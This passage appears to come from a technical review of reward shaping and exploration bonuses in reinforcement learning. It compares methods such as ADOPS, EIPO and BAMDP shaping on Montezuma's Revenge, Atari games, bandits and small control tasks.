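The example shows why this matters if we remove its third action. An agent that always takes the second action gets a total of 9 + 5 = 14. The program raises the first action from 10 to 14, so the two are tied and the agent has no reason to switch. An agent that always takes the first action gets a total of 10, and the program lowers the second action to 10 − ε. Always taking the first action is therefore stable, while always taking the second is unstable.

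The same reasoning applies to larger tasks. If a policy is not optimal for the task, changing its action in some state would improve it. ADOPS makes the new action look at least as good as the old one before the change and strictly better after it, so the policy is unstable.

Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent algorithm would leave an unstable policy, because exploring nearby policies would reveal the better action. This is reasonable in principle, but the better action's advantage can appear very small. In the two-action example, the true difference in task reward is 1, but to an agent that mixes the actions, the first appears better only by an amount proportional to ε. If ε is tiny and the estimates are noisy, the agent could take a long time to notice the difference. If it stops exploring while it prefers the second action, the two actions look equally good to it.

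### When the critics are wrong

The proof uses exact values. For learned critics, the paper briefly argues that bounded approximation errors cause only bounded errors in the values. This argument is incomplete, because a tiny error can send an action to the wrong branch, and the size of the resulting correction depends on the bonus rather than on the error.

Suppose an agent has not yet found any task reward, so all its true task values are 0. One action has a bonus return 2 higher than the state's bonus value. With correct estimates, the second branch applies and the action keeps its whole advantage. If the critic estimates the action's task value as −0.01, the first branch applies and subtracts 1.99 + ε, so the agent has no reason to prefer the more novel action. Early in training, when the agent most needs the bonus, the task critic has the least data for telling good actions from bad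 ones. If the critic instead overestimates a bad action's task value, a harmful bonus can go uncorrected.

Forbes and colleagues acknowledge that the critics are much better later in training, so they also tested action-dependent optimality-preserving explicit shaping (ADOPES), which multiplies F_2 by a weight that rises from 0 to 1. The agent starts with the plain bonus and gets the full correction only at the end, so the guarantee doesn't apply until then.

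### The comparison in Montezuma's Revenge

All the agents received an RND bonus, either unchanged or modified by one of the methods. For PIES, the weight of the bonus fell by 1/15,000 after each training iteration and reached zero halfway through training, so a full run lasted 30,000 iterations. Forbes and colleagues plotted average task reward with standard errors and tested the main differences with t-tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equally good.

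| Method | Runs | Task reward compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RND | 20 | – |
| PBIM, normalised and not | 1 each | None at any point in training |
| GRM with D = 1, normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| GRM with D = 1, not normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| PIES | 20 | Lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher, with no p-value given |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |
| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | Higher, with no p-value given |

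All three versions of ADOPS also did significantly better than PIES (p < 0.0001 for each) and GRM. This is good evidence that ADOPS works better in this game than earlier methods designed to preserve the optimal policy.

The evidence that it beats a plain bonus is weaker. Of the three versions tested, only ADOPES did significantly better (p = 0.038), and that result would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.017.

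The weight of the bonus may also explain part of the difference. The plain RND agents used a weight of 1, the default from the original RND paper. PIES did well early on, when it was effectively plain RND with a slightly smaller, shrinking bonus, so Forbes and colleagues suspected that the default was too high. ADOPES with half the bonus learned fastest, which fits this explanation, but the comparison did not include plain RND with half the bonus. Since ADOPS also reduces some bonuses, its lead over plain RND could come partly from a smaller bonus overall.

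The experiment measures how much task reward agents earn after a fixed amount of training. So it doesn't test the guarantee, which is about the policies that remain after convergence.

### Why the earlier methods did not beat the plain bonus

Forbes and colleagues found that PBIM's large final deductions quickly made the agents nearly certain of which action to take, which prevented further learning.

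They give a similar explanation for GRM. In single runs with a wide range of delays, shorter delays consistently did better, and D = 1 did best. But exploding deductions can't explain why GRM did worse than plain RND even at D = 1, because with γ = 0.99, GRM then deducts only about 1% more than the original bonus.

A more likely reason is that the agent loses each bonus one step after receiving it. Suppose an agent enters an unexplored area where every step has a bonus of 1. Under GRM with D = 1, it gains 1 on entering and then loses about 0.01 on each further step. Because the reward for finding the area is gone one step later, the agent has little incentive to travel far to reach it. This fits the paper's broader claim that ADOPS works better because it allows the total bonus to depend on the agent's actions.

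GRM did slightly better without normalisation, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Forbes and colleagues suggest that a bias towards longer episodes does less harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where all task rewards are positive, than in a maze where the agent should finish quickly.

PIES had a different problem. Its agents never recovered from the loss of the bonus, apparently because they had not learned enough from the task reward to keep up their performance without it. Forbes and colleagues conclude that PIES could either preserve the optimal policy or make good use of the bonus, but struggled to do both. The experiment tested only one fading schedule, and a slower one might have done better. It also applied the weight directly to the bonus, whereas the original method learns a potential from the bonus.

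No independent replication of these results seems to have appeared by late 2026. Bahrpeyma's review repeats the paper's conclusion about Montezuma's Revenge without testing it, but stresses that the guarantee depends on an assumption about the training algorithm.

### Tuning the weight of the bonus

A designer can also leave each bonus as it is and adjust how much the bonuses count overall. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduced extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), which does this automatically. In its ideal form, EIPO maximises task reward plus bonus, subject to the constraint that the agent earns as much task reward as an optimal policy would. The solution is the task-optimal policy with the largest bonus return, and the ideal version of ADOPS uses the same standard for V_I.

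Since nobody knows the optimal task return in advance, EIPO trains two policies. The mixed policy learns from both rewards, and the task policy learns to maximise task reward alone. The task policy's return stands in for the unknown optimum. The mixed policy maximises the discounted sum of

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus,

where α is a number that the program adjusts during training. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task policy, α rises and the bonus counts for less. If the mixed policy earns more, α falls.

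The program alternates between two stages. In one, the task policy collects experience that the program uses to improve the mixed policy. In the other, the mixed policy collects experience for the task policy, which can learn from what the bonus helped the agent find. The program switches stages when the current one stops making progress. Chen and colleagues found that switching after every iteration hurt performance, probably because neither policy had enough time to train.

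If EIPO could enforce the constraint exactly, the mixed policy would be optimal. In practice, EIPO compares the mixed policy only with the best task policy it has found so far. If both policies miss a distant reward, their task returns can be equal, and the constraint then appears satisfied. EIPO also estimates one policy's return from the other's experience, which is accurate only while the two policies are similar.

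In the two-action example, the first action has a task reward of 10 and no bonus, and the second has a task reward of 9 and a bonus of 5. The mixed policy prefers the first action only when α exceeds 4. EIPO starts with α = 0.5 and a step size of 0.005. If the task policy has already found the first action and the program measures the difference of 1 in task reward exactly, α takes 700 updates to reach 4. ADOPS would correct the second action's bonus directly, but could leave only a tiny difference between the two actions.

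### EIPO on 61 Atari games

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with an RND bonus on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method and game. Across the games, plain RND had a 0.49 probability of outperforming agents with no bonus (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so the bonus hurt about as often as it helped. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of outperforming the same agents (0.62 to 0.67).

EIPO also outperformed a version of RND whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule, with a probability of 0.59. In most games α rose during training, which reduced the influence of the bonus. In some it fell, which increased the bonus's influence, and a fixed fading schedule could not have done this. In Carnival, a late fall in α coincided with a jump in performance.

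An average over 61 games could hide poor results in the few where exploration is hard, so the researchers looked separately at the games where plain RND beat agents with no bonus, including Montezuma's Revenge. The scores below are relative to agents with no bonus.

| Method | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RND | 385 | 86 to 757 |
| RND with normalised task rewards | 427 | 87 to 852 |
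| RND with a fading bonus | 384 | 84 to 753 |
| EIPO | 436 | 109 to 875 |

The intervals overlap almost completely, so EIPO kept the benefits of the bonus in these games but did not clearly improve on them. The fading bonus did about as well as plain RND, whereas PIES did poorly in Montezuma's Revenge. This may be because the fading bonus's schedule lowered it to a preset minimum, while PIES removed the bonus completely.

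The researchers also tried several fixed bonus weights in a smaller selection of games. No weight consistently beat both plain RND and no bonus, but EIPO did. EIPO's gains were less consistent when they replaced RND with an older curiosity bonus and kept the same settings, so its settings may need tuning for other bonuses.

Forbes and colleagues cite EIPO but did not include it in their Montezuma's Revenge comparison, so it is unclear which method works better there. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) cites both EIPO and PBIM and continues the constraint-based approach by requiring the policy to improve.

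## Potentials that depend on the agent's history and knowledge

An exploration bonus depends on where the agent has been, and a learned potential depends on what the agent has learned, so neither is a function of the current state alone. The shaping terms still telescope, but the policy-invariance guarantee may hold for a different decision problem. Shaping offsets the Q-values by the negative of the current potential, and this offset is the same for every action in a state only if the state includes everything that determines the potential.

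### Five things a potential can depend on

Bahrpeyma distinguishes five cases by what the state would have to include. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| The potential depends on | Example | State for which the guarantee can hold |
|---|---|---|
| A clock | A distance-based potential whose weight falls on a fixed schedule | Task state and time |
| A statistic that the program can update step by step | The number of different squares visited | Task state and visit counts |
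| The learner's own parameters | The agent's current value estimate | Task state and all the learner's parameters |
| The full history | A rating based on a complete record of the agent's behaviour | The complete history |
| The future | A potential revised with data collected after the step | None |

With a clock, the changing weight w has to be part of the potential, which makes the shaping reward γw_{k+1}Φ(s') − w_kΦ(s). If the program instead multiplies the whole shaping reward by w_k, the terms no longer cancel, because each state's potential gets a larger weight when the agent arrives than when it leaves.

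Visit counts can be added to the state because the new counts follow from the old counts and the next environment state. The learner's own parameters are much harder to add because a neural network may have millions of them, and they differ between learners. Bahrpeyma warns that a guarantee for this enlarged problem does not establish invariance in the original task. Adamczyk and colleagues used the agent's own value estimate as the potential and needed a separate convergence proof.

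The state can't be enlarged to include the future, because the agent has to choose an action before the future happens. The future-agnostic condition in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* rules out bonuses that depend on the future. Recomputing only one of the two potential terms in a stored shaping reward introduces this dependence by accident.

### Subgoals and a learner without memory

The information added to the state affects neither the task rewards nor the transitions, so an optimal policy for the enlarged problem also earns the most task reward. But a learner that sees only the original state is not solving the enlarged problem.

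Subgoals provide a concrete test. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to name a few states that an agent should pass through in order. Their potential is η times the number of subgoals the agent has reached in the episode, where η is a constant. It therefore depends on the history h, and they derive

shaped Q(s, a) = original Q(s, a) − Φ(h).

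They conclude that the best action in each state does not change, because Φ(h) does not depend on a. But the right side of the equation varies with the history h, while the left side has only one value for each state and action, so the equation is correct only if the shaped Q-value also depends on h.

The learner in the four-room maze was Sarsa with a table indexed by the agent's square. If a route through a subgoal and a route around it meet at the same square, the table averages their offsets, which is the bootstrapping error that look-back advice causes. Adding the number of subgoals reached to the state would fix this, and with two subgoals it would only triple the size of the table. The potential would then be a fixed function of the enlarged state. Bahrpeyma classifies the method this way and gives it an exact guarantee, but the Sarsa learner in the experiment did not have the subgoal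 count in its state.

The proof also sums over infinitely many steps, which removes the end term, but the episodes end at the goal. Here the end term depends on the whole route, and the algorithm doesn't reset the potential to zero.

How much this matters depends on η. The goal reward was 1 and γ was 0.99. With η = 0.01, the setting used in the experiment, reaching both subgoals multiplies the final return by 1 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 1.0198. Ignoring random slips, this makes a detour of at most one step worthwhile. A detour on a grid adds an even number of steps, so the best route stays the same. With η = 1, the factor is 2.98, which would make a detour of up to 108 steps worthwhile. Okudo and Yamada found that η = 1 could make performance worse, but did not test whether the end term was the cause.

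At η = 0.01, agents with subgoals from ten participants took an average of 36 episodes to first finish in under 50 steps, compared with 54 for plain Sarsa, but the difference was not statistically significant. Random subgoals did almost as well, at 38 episodes, probably because about 65% of them lay on an optimal route.

A simpler potential, equal to η at the subgoals and 0 everywhere else, did far worse. Agents using it took 376 episodes on average to reach the same level and still needed about 550 steps per episode at the end of training. This potential depends only on the current state and satisfies the 1999 theorem, but the agent loses the reward as soon as it leaves a subgoal. With the history-based potential, the agent keeps almost all of the reward until the end of the episode.

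### Learning as a decision problem

The history can also include everything the agent has observed since training began. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses this idea to describe both exploration bonuses and reward shaping. Its framework is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), whose state consists of the physical state and the history of states, actions and task rewards.

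In a simple two-armed bandit, for example, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but the agent does not know which is which. The ordinary decision process has only one state. In the BAMDP, pulling the left arm leads to one of two new states, depending on whether the arm gives a reward. On the first pull, the two are equally likely. If the left arm gives a reward, the probability that it is the good arm rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the expected reward from pulling it again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it does not, the expected reward from pulling the right arm is 0.82.

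A policy in this process chooses actions based on everything observed so far, so it is a complete learning algorithm. The Bayes-optimal algorithm has the highest expected return, averaged over the tasks the agent might face and weighted by their prior probabilities. This return includes the reward the algorithm earns or gives up while learning. With two pulls and no discounting, the best algorithm earns 0.5 + 0.82 = 1.32 on average.

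Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a BAMDP state into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth to an agent with only its initial knowledge. The value of information is what the agent's later observations add. Before the second pull, these values are 0.5 and 0.32. The first pull is equally informative whether or not it gives a reward.

Many learning algorithms ignore the value of information, because they choose the policy that looks best now and don't plan for changing it later. In another example from the paper, a caterpillar can eat at a weed for a reward of 21 per step. It can also move to a bush, which gives a reward of −5 for the move and has a 0.1 probability of holding food worth 150 per step. With γ = 0.95, staying at the weed is worth 420, and moving to the bush permanently is worth 280 on average. An agent that compares only these fixed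 plans never checks the bush, even though checking it and returning to the weed if it is empty is worth about 600.

A novelty bonus can make up for this blind spot if novelty is a good guide to useful information, which it isn't in the noisy-TV problem.

### The guarantee for meta-learning

For a potential that depends on the history, the shaping reward is

F(h_t) = γΦ(h_t) − Φ(h_{t−1}).

The first guarantee concerns meta-learning, in which an outer learner improves a learning algorithm by training it on many tasks. The outer learner receives the shaping reward, but the histories contain only task rewards. The discounted shaping rewards telescope to −Φ(h_0), which is the same for every algorithm, so the Bayes-optimal algorithms stay optimal. Lidayan and colleagues state that this form of shaping is necessary and sufficient for a general guarantee.

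The theorem requires another condition, because its definition allows any real-valued potential. Each history has only one predecessor, so any bonus fits this form if Φ(h_t) = [F(h_t) + Φ(h_{t−1})]/γ. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1 on every step, for example, the potentials are 0, 1.11, 2.35, 3.72 and so on. They grow so fast that the discounted end term approaches 10, the total discounted value of the bonuses, rather than zero. The potential therefore has to stay bounded or, if the learning period is finite, be zero at the end.

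The proof that the potential form is necessary also has a gap. It assumes that the shaping reward departs from that form at some history, but its counterexample covers only a departure on the first step.

A Bayes-optimal agent may never find the optimal policy for some tasks, and shaping that preserves the Bayes-optimal algorithm does not change this. If γ is 0.5 in the caterpillar example, staying at the weed is worth 42 and checking the bush is worth about 14 on average. The Bayes-optimal caterpillar therefore never checks the bush, even in the 10% of cases where it has food and moving there is worth 145.

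### Why an increasing potential loses its influence

The second guarantee concerns ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent practises one task and the aim is a good final policy. The potential carries over from one episode to the next. For an episode that starts at training step t and lasts N steps,

shaped return = task return − Φ(h_t) + γ^N Φ(h_{t+N}).

The start term is the same for every policy, but the end term can reward a policy for exploring. Lidayan and colleagues deliberately keep the end term. They object to PBIM cancelling every bonus at the end of an episode, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. Keeping the end term means that, early in training, the policy with the highest shaped return may not be the best one for the task.

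If the potential is bounded and never decreases, this distortion fades. Suppose Φ cannot exceed 10, γ = 0.99 and each episode lasts 50 steps, so γ^50 is about 0.605. Suppose also that the best policy earns 0.2 more task reward than a policy that explores more. The table shows the largest advantage the end term could give the policy that explores more.

| Potential at the start of the episode | Largest possible increase | Largest advantage from shaping | Could it outweigh 0.2? |
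|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.03 | Yes |
| 9 | 1 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.06 | No |

The argument still works if the potential settles below its upper limit, which can happen when the agent stops exploring before it has seen everything. Once the potential has almost stopped rising, the agent's policy gains almost nothing from further increases, and any other policy would get at most that tiny amount less from the end term. So if the agent's policy still has the highest shaped return, its task return must be nearly the highest too.

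The theorem states that, for any margin ε, there is a point in training after which a policy that maximises the shaped return is within ε of the best task return. It doesn't establish when that point comes, and it assumes that the learning algorithm finds such a policy.

The potential must have an upper limit and must never fall. Without the limit, the agent could keep earning reward for new but useless observations. If the potential could fall, the agent could earn the same advantage in every episode. For example, a potential of 5 in front of a television and 0 elsewhere would add 0.605 × 5, or about 3, to every episode that ended there.

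The proof also requires all episodes to have the same length. If the potential has settled at 10, the end term is 3.66 for an episode of 100 steps and 1.34 for one of 200 steps, so the agent gains by finishing early no matter how long it trains. The paper corrects this by adding the shaping rewards the agent would have received if its history had stayed fixed until the maximum length. Both episodes then have an end term of 1.34.

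### Tests with bandits, levers and a car

Lidayan and colleagues tested the first guarantee on the two-armed bandit with ten pulls per task. An outer learner trained a recurrent neural network to choose the arms. Early in training, the network switched between arms too much, so they set the potential to the number of times it had pulled the first arm to give a reward, and to zero after the last pull. Over ten runs, this shaping helped the outer learner find a good strategy sooner and did not prevent it from reaching the optimal one.

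Using the same number directly as a bonus led to a worse strategy. If the agent tries both arms equally often, the first win comes from the bad arm one time in ten. With the direct bonus, the network learned to keep pulling that arm no matter how rarely it won.

The next test had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried, and γ was 0.9. If the agent has tried n levers, pulling a new one gives a shaping reward of 0.9 − 0.1n, while repeating an old one gives −0.1n. Pulling a new lever earns 0.9 more at once but lowers the shaping reward by 0.1 on every later step, and these reductions also add up to 0.9 after discounting. A DQN agent that always observes the same state cannot connect the later reductions with the lever that caused them, so the shaping can still encourage exploration. Once the agent has tried every lever,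 every pull gives a shaping reward of −10.

Over 32 runs, agents with this potential tried more levers than agents that relied on random exploration, and settled on the right one. Agents with a bonus for varied recent choices kept switching between the right lever and others because switching continued to earn them the bonus.

A Mountain Car experiment compared three uses of the car's distance from the valley bottom, with ten runs each. When the distance was a plain bonus, PPO agents learned to avoid the goal and collect more bonus. As a state potential, it preserved the optimal policy but did not speed up learning, perhaps because the agent lost reward whenever the car rolled back. When the potential was a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far in training, agents learned to reach the goal sooner than agents without shaping. These are small tasks, and the tests did not include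 PBIM, GRM or ADOPS.

### Which bonuses fit

The second guarantee applies to a bonus if it rewards an increase in something the agent accumulates and cannot lose. Several common bonuses need changes before the guarantee applies to them.

| Basis of the bonus | Does it fit? | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different states visited | Yes, if the number of states is finite | None |
| Certainty about how the task works | Not always, since certainty can fall | Use the highest certainty so far |
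| Error in predicting the latest observation | No, since it rises and falls | Split it into two potentials |
| Randomness of recent actions | No, for the same reason | The paper offers none |
| Closeness to a known goal | No, but it can be an ordinary state potential | Use standard potential-based shaping |

Lidayan and colleagues list count-based bonuses and information gain as natural fits, but both need care. The usual count-based bonus, 1/√n for the nth visit to a state, shrinks over time, but its running total has no upper limit. The number of different states visited is a safer potential. Information gain rewards a fall in uncertainty, but uncertainty can rise again. In the bandit, a win and then a loss on the left arm take the agent's belief from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5.

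Two potentials based on prediction error have been proposed, one for novel states and one for learning how the environment works. The first is the error of a fixed model, which depends only on the current state. The second is the best accuracy the agent's learned model has reached so far on a fixed test set of transitions. The fixed model and the test set can occasionally be replaced between episodes, but the test set has to stay the same long enough for the accuracy to level off.

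They tried this on a row of eight states with a noisy television near the start and a reward at the far end. Q-learning agents with a strong curiosity bonus stayed at the television and earned almost no task reward. With the two potentials, agents found the reward sooner than agents without a bonus and kept collecting it. The researchers chose the fixed model's errors by hand so that distant states looked more novel. The test therefore shows that the conversion removes the incentive to watch television, but not how well a learned measure of novelty would guide exploration.
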